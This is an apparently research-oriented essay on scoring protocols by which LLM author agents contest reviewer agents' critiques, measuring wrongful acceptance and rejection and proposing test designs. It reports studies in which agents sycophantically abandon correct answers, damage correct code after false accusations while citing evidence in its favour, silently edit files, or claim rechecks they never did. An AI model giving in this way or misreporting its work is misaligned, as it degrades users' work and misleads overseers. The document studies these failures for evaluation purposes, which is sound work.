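# Scoring contest protocols on both wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection of critiques

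## Author agents, reviewer agents and the right to contest a critique

Many systems built on large language models divide a job among several agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code editor or a test runner. Commonly, an author agent produces a piece of work, and a reviewer agent inspects it and raises critiques. A critique is one specific claim that something in the work is wrong or should change. Some systems have the author carry out whatever the reviewer asks for, while others let the author dispute a critique before the work changes. The rules for such disputes are called a contest protocol.

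Contest protocols differ in how many rounds the agents may argue, what evidence each must bring and who decides when they cannot agree. Anyone setting up a team of author and reviewer agents has to choose between protocols, and so needs to know which handles critiques better and under what conditions. For example, a protocol may work well with a careful reviewer but badly with a careless one.

Suppose an author agent submits a patch to a function that averages a list of response times, and the reviewer agent objects that the patch does not handle an empty list. The author may concede and add a branch for that case. It may rebut with evidence, such as the line where the calling code already filters out empty lists. Or it may ask for a failing case, meaning an input on which the function gives a wrong result. The author should fix the patch if an empty list can reach the function and crash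 it. Otherwise, the new branch is unnecessary, and a careless edit might break working code.

A critique is valid if the defect it claims exists under a standard that the experimenter fixed before the test, such as a hidden test suite or a written specification. Without such a standard, whichever agent argued better would be counted as right.

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, describes a similar exchange, with a user in the reviewer's place. An agent had code that passed all 153 tests when the user complained about it without naming a failing case. The agent rewrote the code and broke three tests. A second agent, which had recorded its checks before reading the complaint, kept the code and asked which case had failed.

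Working contest protocols already exist. *DIAGPaper* (2026) presents a system that looks for weaknesses in scientific papers. Its author agent uses evidence from the paper under review to challenge each weakness that the reviewer agents allege. The argument stops when the reviewer cannot counter that evidence, when both agents agree that the weakness is partly valid, or after three rounds if the combined score for validity and evidence is still too low. In the coding workflow in *Adversarial Review* (2026), a separate critic agent contests the review, and no edits are allowed until the reviewer and critic converge on a consistent review. However, agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right, because a confident but wrong rebuttal can persuade a reviewer to withdraw a report of a real bug.

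### Why reviewers err and authors give in

The best figures on reviewers' mistakes come from human developers' responses to AI reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of reviews by CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, mainly because the reviews clashed with coding practices or made invalid suggestions. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives the sample size as 31,073 pairs of review and response. The rejection rate is a poor estimate of how many critiques were invalid, because developers also rejected comments that were redundant, out of scope or a matter of taste (one offered to condense repetitive test assertions), and they may have rejected some correct ones.

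Other errors occur when the agent misreads the code or invents something about it. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, a 2026 study of developers' replies to reviewer agents, describes several examples. In one, the agent warned that a change had removed required Java setup steps and would break the build, and the developer replied that the steps had never existed.

An author agent that accepts a critique like that may be showing sycophancy, which means agreeing with another party at the expense of accuracy. Most research on sycophancy concerns users rather than reviewer agents. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, point to training on human preferences. A rater may score a reply that apologises and offers an alternative above one that insists, even if the original answer was right. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, suggest a second cause, that training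 data may contain few challenges and that the model was wrong in most of them. They fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7b, on synthetic conversations in which half of the challenges were justified. In the best variant, which mixed in ordinary instruction data, the loss of accuracy under challenge fell from 9.5 to 3.8 percentage points. This result is consistent with their hypothesis but does not prove it.

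A complaint also seems to work more as pressure than as information. Bui found that a bare complaint lowered an agent's confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code met the disputed requirement. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning traces of models that had yielded to a persistent, mistaken user, and found that the correct position was still present in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. If author agents behave the same way towards reviewers, better knowledge of the code will not be enough to protect good work.

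### What a single error rate hides

The wrongful acceptance rate (WA) is the share of invalid critiques that an author agent accepts. The wrongful rejection rate (WR) is the share of valid critiques that it rejects or fails to act on. Partial fixes and concessions without an edit make these errors harder to count.

Contest protocols should be scored on both wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection, because it is easy to eliminate either one alone. If the author never changes anything, no critique is wrongly accepted, but every real bug remains. Requiring the author to accept every critique prevents wrongful rejections, but then all of the reviewer's mistakes are accepted too.

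Real models fall at different points along this line. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, showed them the answers of six simulated peers, and let them answer again. The six peers all gave the same wrong answer in one condition and the right answer in another. The table below gives the results for runs in which no peer was labelled an authority.

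| Model | Right answers abandoned after wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected after right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |

Gemma ranks first by a wide margin in the first column, but the second column exactly reverses the ranking of the four models because Gemma hardly responded to its peers at all. The models differ mostly in how readily they change position, and the first column alone doesn't show whether they do so for good reasons.

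The peers in this experiment gave answers without arguments, and the model had no chance to rebut them, so the percentages do not estimate WA and WR under a contest protocol. They do suggest that wrong and right peers need not sway a model equally. Pooled over the models, harmful changes rose from 15.6% when the peers disagreed to 62.9% when they were unanimously wrong, while beneficial changes rose only from 32.7% to 51.5% when they were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues caution that the questions a model first got wrong were probably the harder ones.

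### From FlipFlop to SycEval

Early experiments mostly measured wrongful acceptance. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues gave seven classification tasks to ten models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. After each answer, a simulated user challenged the model with one of five lines, such as "Are you sure?" or the same question preceded by a claim to hold a doctorate in linguistics, and the model confirmed or changed its answer. Across 67,640 conversations, the models on average changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. The loss depended heavily on the wording, at 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" None of the five lines names a defect, so none is a critique in the strict sense.

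The main score was final accuracy minus initial accuracy, which combines gains from corrected mistakes with losses from abandoned right answers. This hides how well a model discriminates between its right and wrong answers. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, mostly because about 88.4% of its initial answers were right. Changing 10.4% of those lowered accuracy by roughly 9.2 points, while changing 30.3% of the remaining 11.6% could raise it by 3.5 at most. With more initial mistakes to correct, the same two rates of change could have produced a gain.

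Laban and colleagues recognized the other weakness of their score, which is that a "stubborn" model, trained never to change an answer, would lose no accuracy and so get the best possible result. A year later, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) reported something close to this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. When they gave the same challenge to Llama-3.1-70B, its accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 40.1%. Versions they trained only to resist persuasion lost just 0.4 points, nearly perfect if judged by the loss alone, but their average accuracy before the challenge was only 43.9% and varied greatly between training runs.

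For that reason the same researchers built a test set in which half the items called for resistance and half for a change of mind. Models trained only to resist or only to accept did badly on the half their training neglected. Training on a balanced mix raised average accuracy on the set from 48.9% to 63.9% across three models.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) names the two directions in which a rebuttal can change a model's answer. A change from wrong to right is progressive sycophancy, and a change from right to wrong is regressive. The study put mathematical and medical questions to three commercial models and then rebutted their answers at four strengths, starting with a plain contradiction and adding in turn a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. Of 15,345 responses, 43.52% were progressive changes and 14.66% were regressive, 58.19% in all.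 Plain contradictions produced the most progressive changes, and rebuttals with citations produced the highest regressive rates. The citation result is a concern for any contest protocol that rewards whatever looks like evidence.

Both percentages are shares of all responses, not of the initially wrong and initially right ones respectively, so they do not show that the models accepted correction three times as readily as misinformation. If half of the initial answers had been wrong, the models would have corrected 87% of their mistakes and abandoned 29% of their right answers. If four fifths had been wrong, the same published totals would mean that the models corrected 54% of their mistakes and abandoned 73% of their right answers. WA and WR therefore need separate denominators.

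Another problem with SycEval's overall rate, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, is that it counts both warranted corrections and unwarranted retreats. Huang and Zhang (2026) make the same complaint about any single flip rate in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. The separate figures avoid this problem, but later users of a benchmark do not always keep both. For example, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses SycEval's rebuttals to study how sycophancy emerges during training, and focuses on the regressive cases.

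### What newer models do

The FlipFlop and SycEval results describe models that developers have long since replaced. Many current models pass the simple versions of the test. When *Narration-of-Thought* tried short pushback probes on four models in 2026, 22 of its 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method showed no sycophantic responses. The samples were small, but a probe can't be used to rank models if nearly all of them score zero.

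Models still give in under longer or more realistic pressure. Tang and colleagues had a second model play a user who was always wrong and adapted each objection to the last reply. Between 0% and 57% of conversations with post-trained models ended in collapse within five turns, and between 20% and 97% within twenty-five, depending on the model and the type of question. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the firmest of the four commercial models on questions with a false premise, the rate on those questions rose from 25% to 65%. A protocol that allows many rounds of argument may therefore give a mistaken reviewer more chances to win.

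Bui measured false reversal rates of 8.5% to 17.3% for five recent Gemini models on SycEval's questions under standard prompting. A false reversal occurs when mistaken criticism turns a right answer into a wrong one. These rates are lower than many that FlipFlop reports for abandoned right answers, but the questions and challenges differ too much for a direct comparison.

A model's rank also depends on the form of the challenge. Huang and Zhang tested eleven frontier models on moral vignettes and compared users who state the opposite opinion with users who dispute the answer without offering another. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01 over a panel of ten. GPT-5 mini shifted by 38.1 points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion and by 4.7 when the user made a hedged dispute, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted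 by 13.1 and 21.7. Claude Opus 5 did not shift in either case. Since the researchers did not treat the vignettes as having right answers, their measurements cannot show whether its steadiness was sound judgement or stubbornness.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents CAVE-Bench, the experiment closest to an author agent at work. The researchers gave 14 recent models finished, correct work in a realistic coding environment, then falsely blamed that work for a later failure. The agent could not access the facts that would refute the accusation, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. The stronger models often damaged the work after finding and citing evidence in its favour, so a grader who read only their explanations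 could easily have missed the damage.

Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, however, so an agent that always refused to change finished work would record no damage. Mao and colleagues say the design extends to warranted accusations, but that test would need to include real faults for the agent to fix.

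## What counts as a wrongful acceptance or a wrongful rejection

An author agent can accept a critique in its reply and reject it in practice, or the other way round. Whatever it does, the work may end up better or worse than before. An experimenter can therefore count wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections at three levels:

| Level | Error if the critique is invalid | Error if the critique is valid |
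|---|---|---|
| Reply | The author concedes the point | The author disputes the point or passes over it |
| Change | The author makes the change that the critique asks for | The disputed behaviour or content stays as it was |
| Outcome | The revision introduces a defect (damage, if the work was correct before) | The defect is still there after the revision |

The middle column lists the errors that count towards WA, and the right column lists those that count towards WR. The denominators are the same at every level.

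The levels can easily disagree. Suppose an empty list really can reach the function that averages response times and crash it. The author might thank the reviewer and resubmit the same code, accepting the critique in its reply but rejecting it in the change. It might argue that the objection is mistaken but add the missing branch anyway. Or it might agree and make the function return zero for an empty list. That stops the crash, but a service that handled no requests now appears to be the fastest, so the work is still flawed.

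The two entries for change differ because an invalid critique does not identify a real defect. Repairing a defect changes how the work behaves, but an edit made in response to an invalid critique may change nothing that a test can detect, so the experimenter has to check whether the author did what the reviewer asked.

Validity needs a firm definition. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, and calls it valid only if a verifier upholds the witness within a fixed budget. This definition makes sense for grading critics, but in a test of authors it would count a true claim with poor evidence as invalid, and an author that dismissed the claim would commit no error even though the bug remained. It is better to record whether the reviewer supplied usable evidence separately from whether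 the claim is true. If a protocol tells authors to demand evidence, they will probably reject more critiques that are true but unsupported, and separate records would make this visible.

### Why replies are hard to score

Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, studied a system in which one agent proposes biological mechanisms to explain a surprising experimental finding and a critic agent challenges them. A language-model judge split the critiques into 332 demands and labelled what the proposer did with each. It labelled 61% "conceded", meaning that the proposer withdrew, corrected or weakened its claim, and 27% "answered", meaning that the proposer gave a reason or evidence, or stated a ground for refusing. Another 9% were "partial", meaning that the reply left some of the demand unmet, and 3% were "dropped", meaning that the proposer never took the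 demand up.

These labels suit contest protocols because they distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence. But they cannot be used to measure WA or WR, because the judge was told to ignore which side was right, and nobody yet knows whether the proposed mechanisms are true. Conceding 61% of demands could be excellent or terrible, depending on whether those demands were valid. Byun and colleagues note that the labels do not show whether the critiques improved the hypotheses.

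A single label for a whole reply is even cruder. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models with requests for search terms or academic papers about false statements, and labelled individual phrases in the replies as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. Overall, 29.4% of responses to these requests mixed pushback with affirmation, as did 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Mixed responses tended to put the affirmation first, so a grader who relied on the opening lines would mistake many refusals for concessions.

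Human readers often missed the pushback. In an experiment with 300 crowdworkers, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after reading responses with indirect pushback, compared with 46.7% after explicit refutation. The crowdworkers were playing students looking for study material, so these rates do not apply to reviewer agents, but a model that grades transcripts has to read the same kind of prose. Labelling phrases is at least feasible, since pairs of native speakers agreed well on the labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 or higher in each language).

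Some acceptances do not appear in the agent's reply. Bui found that standard agents edited source files after more than half of mistaken complaints, in some cases without explicitly agreeing with the critic. Agents may also claim work they have not done. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for describing agent behavior, has a separate label for agents that claim to have rechecked something after a challenge but show no sign of having done so.

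### What counts as a change

Comparing the files before and after the exchange avoids these problems but creates others. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, built revision histories for 12 small Python programs, each with a known defect and a hidden set of tests. One rule treated a review comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed. Of 631 revisions that still contained the defect, the rule marked 460 (73%) as resolved. Alenezi deliberately included reformatting, partial fixes and defects that later returned, so the 73% does not estimate how often the rule fails in real projects. The rule also missed some real repairs that added code around the line without changing it.

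Rerunning the reviewer's own example can also miss a remaining defect. In one program, a function should refuse every quantity that is not positive, and the reviewer points out that it accepts −3. A check for negative numbers would refuse −3 but still accept zero. When Alenezi tested the revisions with the reviewer's examples alone, 37% of those that still had the defect passed as fixed. With two more tests from the hidden set, the share fell to 11%. A partial fix like this check should count as an acceptance when scoring the change and as a failed repair when scoring the outcome.

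Sometimes a revision changes a lot but leaves the disputed point alone. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.2 acted as a side-job adviser with instructions to decline off-topic questions. It answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the feedback pointed out that it should have declined. In each revision, GPT-5.2 still argued that painting matters and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to commissions. A comparison of the texts would find many changes, but none of them addressed the feedback.

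Some changes to an answer have nothing to do with the critique. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) counted every changed answer as a decision to revise, and they acknowledge that this cannot separate deliberate revision from randomness or from working the problem out again. In one of Yen and colleagues' benchmarks, fresh attempts without any feedback fixed 36.5% of the requirements that the first attempt had failed. Critiques by a model that could not see the grading criteria led to about the same share of fixes (36.8%), while critiques by a model that could see them led to 73.8%. An experiment on contest protocols therefore needs a control condition in which the author revises its work without a critique.

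### One author and three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, traced every objection to its outcome. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the author of the solutions, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed all 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers. The reviewers were Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b (a mid-sized model from another family) and Llama-3.1-8B (which can solve almost none of the problems). Each reviewer either accepted a solution or objected with a written critique, and after an objection the author produced one revision. The author could return its answer unchanged but could not reply to the critique, so this was not a contest protocol.

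Tanveer sorted the objections by what happened to the answer. A repair turned a wrong answer into the right one, damage turned a right answer into a wrong one, and a miscorrection replaced one wrong answer with another. The remaining objections left the answer unchanged.

| Reviewer | Objections | Repair | Damage | Miscorrection | No change, answer wrong | No change, answer right | Final accuracy |
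|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own model | 59 | 9 | 3 | 23 | 9 | 15 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review caught the most errors, with objections to 41 of the 48 wrong answers, compared with 27 for gpt-oss-20b. It also produced objections to 18 of the 52 right answers, a false alarm rate of 35%, while gpt-oss-20b produced only one. Only the gain from gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant (p = 0.0005).

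The self-reviewer raised 18 false alarms, but the author lost only three correct answers because it returned the same answer the other 15 times. Counting only lost answers therefore makes the reviewer look almost harmless. In one of the three cases, the reviewer cited the nine-point circle to argue that a count of circles must be smaller, and the author changed a correct 17 to 7. If the author had accepted every false alarm and lost all 18 answers, its final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it achieved with no review. Tanveer uses this scenario to measure the harm the critiques could have done, and does not predict that an author would comply so fully.

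An author that rarely revises can make a bad reviewer look safe because it seldom acts on the reviewer's false alarms. The harm may appear only later, when someone swaps in a more compliant author or adopts a protocol that encourages concessions. To detect this risk beforehand, an experimenter has to report both how many false alarms the reviewer raised and how many the author acted on. An author that rarely revises can also waste a good reviewer's critiques. Tanveer cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a team with a more precise reviewer did worse than a group discussion because the reviewer's critiques were less likely to affect the final answer.

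Tanveer attributes the unchanged answers to "revision inertia", but inertia was probably not the only cause. After self-review, the author changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that drew an objection (78%) and only 3 of the 18 right ones (17%). Inertia alone would have led it to keep both at similar rates. The author may have recognised the bad objections, or it may have solved each problem again and reached the same answer wherever the problem was within its ability. The experiment had no condition in which the author revised without a critique, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

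In the same data, the WR depends heavily on the level at which it is measured. If every objection to a right answer counts as an invalid critique and every objection to a wrong answer as a valid one, the WR for self-review is 9 of 41, or 22%, at the level of change. At the level of outcome it is 78%, because the author repaired only 9 of the 41 answers. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures are 11% and 56%. These figures are approximate because a reviewer can object to a wrong answer for a bad reason, and Tanveer did not grade the reasoning in each critique.

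Tanveer describes the experiment as a controlled pilot. It used one author, one benchmark, one round of revision and only problems with numerical answers. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions. A usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances, so that reviewer may be better at finding errors than the table suggests. Its lead over self-review in final accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.238), and the finding about damage is based on only three cases.

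### When good feedback fails

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use feedback that is close to ideal. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and a full solution where one existed, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could each make up to ten attempts at a question. Their accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below what they would have reached if they had used all the good feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models ended 15% to 25% short of that level. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

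The researchers then classified the questions that the Claude models never solved. In 62.8% to 100% of these, depending on the dataset and model version, the models failed because they did not use clear and accurate feedback. Faulty feedback explained most of the rest. The failures were not clearly linked to the model's initial confidence, how familiar the topic was or how many reasoning steps a question needed. Making a model discard its earlier wrong answers helped but did not close the gap.

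Jiang and colleagues call this "feedback resistance", a term that suggests refusal even though a model may accept a correction and still lack the skill to carry it out. In one task that required multiplication under the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, no model exceeded 20% accuracy even after ten attempts. The final answer alone cannot show whether a model was unwilling or unable to apply the correction.

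Nilayam and colleagues separately measure how often a model changes an answer and how often the new answer is wrong, both in debates between agents and in self-correction by single models. The rate of change varied more than tenfold between models and benchmarks, but in every setting they analysed, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

These experiments mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, but some newer models have the same problem. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 842 revisions, and it rated 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. On coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Many revisions that addressed all of the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement the previous version had met. The models in these tests could not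 contest the feedback, so the results do not show whether a right of reply would help them understand it or give them more room to resist it.

### Which level to report first

The primary wrongful acceptance (WA) and wrongful rejection (WR) rates should be based on changes to the work. A contest protocol governs whether the author acts on a critique, and changes to the work are the most direct evidence of that decision. Replies are ambiguous and sometimes misleading. Outcomes also depend on how well the author makes repairs, which is why the WR for Tanveer's self-review rises from 22% to 78% when outcomes are counted.

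If only changes were counted, an author could get a WR of zero by replacing every disputed answer with a random number. The main results should therefore report repair and damage rates alongside WA and WR. Labels for replies are best kept as a diagnostic. For example, they can show whether a protocol's WR is high because the author argued against valid critiques or because it overlooked them. An author that asks for a failing case has not yet decided, so scoring should wait until the exchange is over.

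### Hard cases

A reviewer may correctly identify a defect but propose the wrong fix. Suppose it reports that an empty list crashes the averaging function and proposes returning zero, although the specification requires an empty result. The experimenter should treat this as two critiques, a valid one about the crash and an invalid one about the return value. An author that returns zero has correctly accepted the first but wrongly accepted the second. An author that fixes the crash by returning an empty result has handled both correctly. A single score for the whole message would not distinguish these two authors.

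Reviewers also report real defects but give the wrong location. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight models to find the first false step in solutions to physics problems. Without access to the correct answer, the models flagged 62% of the flawed solutions on average but named the right step in only 26%. The reference labels came from physicists and from a debate between models. Where both named a step, they agreed only 51% of the time. A standard that required the exact location would therefore be unreliable.

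The experimenter should count a critique as valid if the failure it describes really occurs. If an empty list crashes the program, a critique that describes the crash is valid even if it blames the wrong function, and the author accepts it by stopping the crash, wherever the edit is. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, gives its judges a similar rule, with a warning that the real defect may be a few hundred lines outside the marked code. A critique is invalid if the failure it describes never happens, even if the work contains another bug. For mathematical work, *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has useful labels that distinguish a new mistake from a step that is wrong only because it relies on an earlier mistake. An objection to such a step is best scored as valid but misplaced.

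Some critiques combine a valid point with an invalid one, such as a report of the crash and a complaint about rounding that follows the specification. The author should see the critique as the reviewer wrote it, but the experimenter should score each point separately. An author that fixes the crash and defends the rounding has then made two correct decisions. *Rubricon* (2026) similarly advises splitting most grading criteria joined by "and", but keeping parts together if neither is useful alone, like latitude and longitude. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) instead rates what proportion of a critique is correct, weighted by how much each claim matters to the critique. That describes the critique well, but the experimenter cannot tell from a rating of 0.5 which half the author accepted.

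A reviewer might also make a sensible request that lies outside the task, such as asking the function to report the median as well. Similar cases are common. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* classed 42% of the 17,500 reviews that developers rejected as valid but inconsistent with the developers' coding practices. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* describes developers who acknowledged a suggestion and postponed it. Such requests should form a separate class outside both WA and WR, with a note of how often the author carries them out. Counting them as valid would penalise an author for keeping to its task, but they are reasonable suggestions and shouldn't count as invalid either. If the instructions forbid extra changes, however, carrying out the request is a wrongful acceptance. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses the rule "A critique is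 not a work order" to judge agents that do more than the user asked.

A valid critique counts as wrongly rejected if the author replies "you are right" but changes nothing. The defect remains, and readers of the reply may think it was fixed. The author might postpone the fix or hand it to another agent, so the experimenter needs to decide in advance which version of the work counts as final. If the critique was invalid, the same reply without an edit is not a wrongful acceptance, but it is worth recording as a false concession because another agent may act on it.

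An author may act on an invalid critique without breaking anything, for example by adding a check for empty lists that the calling code already filters out. This is a wrongful acceptance without damage, because the author misjudged the critique. The edit may seem harmless only because the tests do not cover the inputs it affects. Reporting damage separately keeps such an edit from looking as serious as a broken function. An author that adds only a comment or a test to support its rebuttal has not accepted the critique.

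## Building test cases that cross critique validity with the state of the work

A fair test of a contest protocol separately varies whether the critique is valid and whether the work is flawed. If the two always go together, an author can score well by judging only the work. Varying them separately gives four kinds of test case, or cells.

| | Valid critique | Invalid critique |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed work | The reviewer names a real defect | Something is wrong, but not what the reviewer names |
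| Correct work | Possible only if "valid" has a broader standard than "correct" | The reviewer objects to something that is right |

### Why single-answer questions fill only two cells

If a mathematics problem has one right answer and the whole critique is "this is wrong", the critique is valid exactly when the answer is wrong. Two combinations therefore can't occur: an invalid critique of flawed work and a valid critique of correct work. The bare challenges in FlipFlop have this form.

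An author can pass such a test without weighing the critique. It can solve the problem again, keep its answer if the two attempts agree, and change it if they don't. If the second attempt were always right, the rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection would both be zero. A protocol might also lower both rates just by giving the author more time to think, and the experimenter could mistake this for a benefit of the right to argue.

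It helps a little if the critique proposes its own answer, because it can then be invalid even when the work is wrong. For example, if the author wrote 9 and the right answer is 15, the critique "This is wrong, it should be 12" is invalid. The question needs at least three possible answers, because with only two, anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer must be right.

Research on how people use advice from AI systems has the same structure. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, first alone and then with a classifier's advice. Recording the first decision matters because a person whose final answer matches the advice may have already held that answer. The researchers crossed the first decision with the correctness of the advice and left out cases where the advice matched the first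 decision, since those cases don't show whom the person relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the four outcomes that remain. A person who was right either keeps their answer despite wrong advice or switches to the wrong answer, and a person who was wrong either follows right advice or ignores it.

Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong initial decisions that people corrected after right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right initial decisions that they kept after wrong advice. Subtracting each from 1 gives close counterparts of WR and WA. Without explanations, people ignored 70% of the right advice and followed 28% of the wrong advice. When the classifier also highlighted the words that influenced it, the figures were 61% and 31%, and only the drop from 70% to 61% was statistically significant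 (p = 0.05).

The classifier was right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. A contest test should likewise fix the number of cases in each cell instead of taking whatever a reviewer agent produces. But their task had only two answers, so a person who was wrong could never receive advice that was both different and wrong, which left the cell for flawed work with an invalid critique empty here too.

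### A patch with four requirements

Work with several requirements can fill that cell. Suppose the function that averages response times must return an empty result for an empty list, leave out requests that timed out, convert readings in seconds to milliseconds, and round the average to a whole millisecond. Patch A handles timeouts and rounding correctly, but it crashes on an empty list and mixes up the units. If the reviewer writes one critique per requirement, each claiming that the patch fails it, two are valid and two are invalid. The author can no longer decide which critiques to accept just by knowing that the patch is flawed.

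The experimenter can then add Patch B, which has the opposite faults, and Patch C, which meets all four requirements.

| Critique | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An empty list crashes the function" | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| "The function treats seconds as milliseconds" | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| "The average includes requests that timed out" | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
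| "The function does not round the average" | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |

Each critique is worded the same way for all three patches. An author that judged by wording alone would accept equal shares of the valid and invalid critiques, so its WA and WR would add up to 100%. An author that judged only whether the patch as a whole was flawed would accept every critique of Patches A and B and none of the critiques of Patch C. Its WR would be zero but its WA would be 50%, whereas the same approach would earn a perfect score in a single-answer test.

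An author could still recheck every requirement and ignore the critique, so each run should present only one critique. The defects it doesn't mention then serve as a control. If the author repairs 90% of the defects that a critique names and 60% of those that it doesn't, naming a defect raises the repair rate by about 30 percentage points. The control runs without a critique are still needed, because any objection, valid or not, may prompt the author to check everything.

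Flawed work with an invalid critique tests whether the author can recognize that the work has a flaw, but not the one the critique names. An author with good reason to doubt Patch A might accept the complaint about rounding, break a correct line and leave the crash in place. If it instead defends the rounding and finds the crash by itself, it has handled the critique correctly, and the repair should be counted separately. Such cases may be common, since the models that Yeadon and colleagues tested often flagged a flawed solution but named the wrong step.

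Correct work cannot receive a valid critique if the experimenter judges both by the same standard, because a patch that meets every requirement has no defect to criticize. The combination is possible only if the experimenter judges the work by a narrower standard, such as a final answer or a test suite, and the critique by a broader one, such as the reasoning or the full specification. For example, a proof may reach the right result through a false step, or a patch may pass every test and still write passwords to a log file. These cases can expose an author that dismisses any objection once its tests pass. An evaluation that includes them should state both standards, and one that uses a single standard should report only the other three combinations of work and critique.

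### The author's own work and planted work

The experimenter can let the author produce the work, or plant work and tell the author it is its own. Work the author actually produced is more realistic, but the number of flawed cases then depends on the author's ability. A strong author may supply very few, mostly on the hardest tasks, and two authors will not face the same defects. With planted work, the experimenter can cover every combination of critique validity and work state and give every author the same cases.

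However, authors may treat planted work differently from their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors either in a model's own earlier text or in the user's message. Fourteen open models without special reasoning training corrected far fewer errors in their own text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. The blind spot is 1 minus the ratio of the success rate on the model's own text to the success rate on the user's, so a model that fixed 80% of errors in the user's text and 28% in its own would have a blind spot of 65%.

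Tsui's main test included no critiques of the errors, so the gap does not measure resistance to critiques. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the gap by 89.3%, which suggests that even an empty objection could prompt a useful recheck. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Planted errors may therefore be much easier to recognise than the ones an author makes itself, so a WR measured on planted work may be too low.

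Whether the author can see its earlier answer also matters. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it that another model had picked the other one. Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time when its first choice was visible and 85.0% when it was hidden. In a separate test with trivially easy questions, the researchers replaced the visible answer with a wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was shown, so it was evidently checking the visible answer, not just copying it. If one contest protocol shows the author its original work and another shows only a summary, this effect may explain part of the difference in their results.

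The author may also notice the planting. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models sometimes recognise that someone else wrote their earlier turns, or revert to their usual answer without mentioning it.

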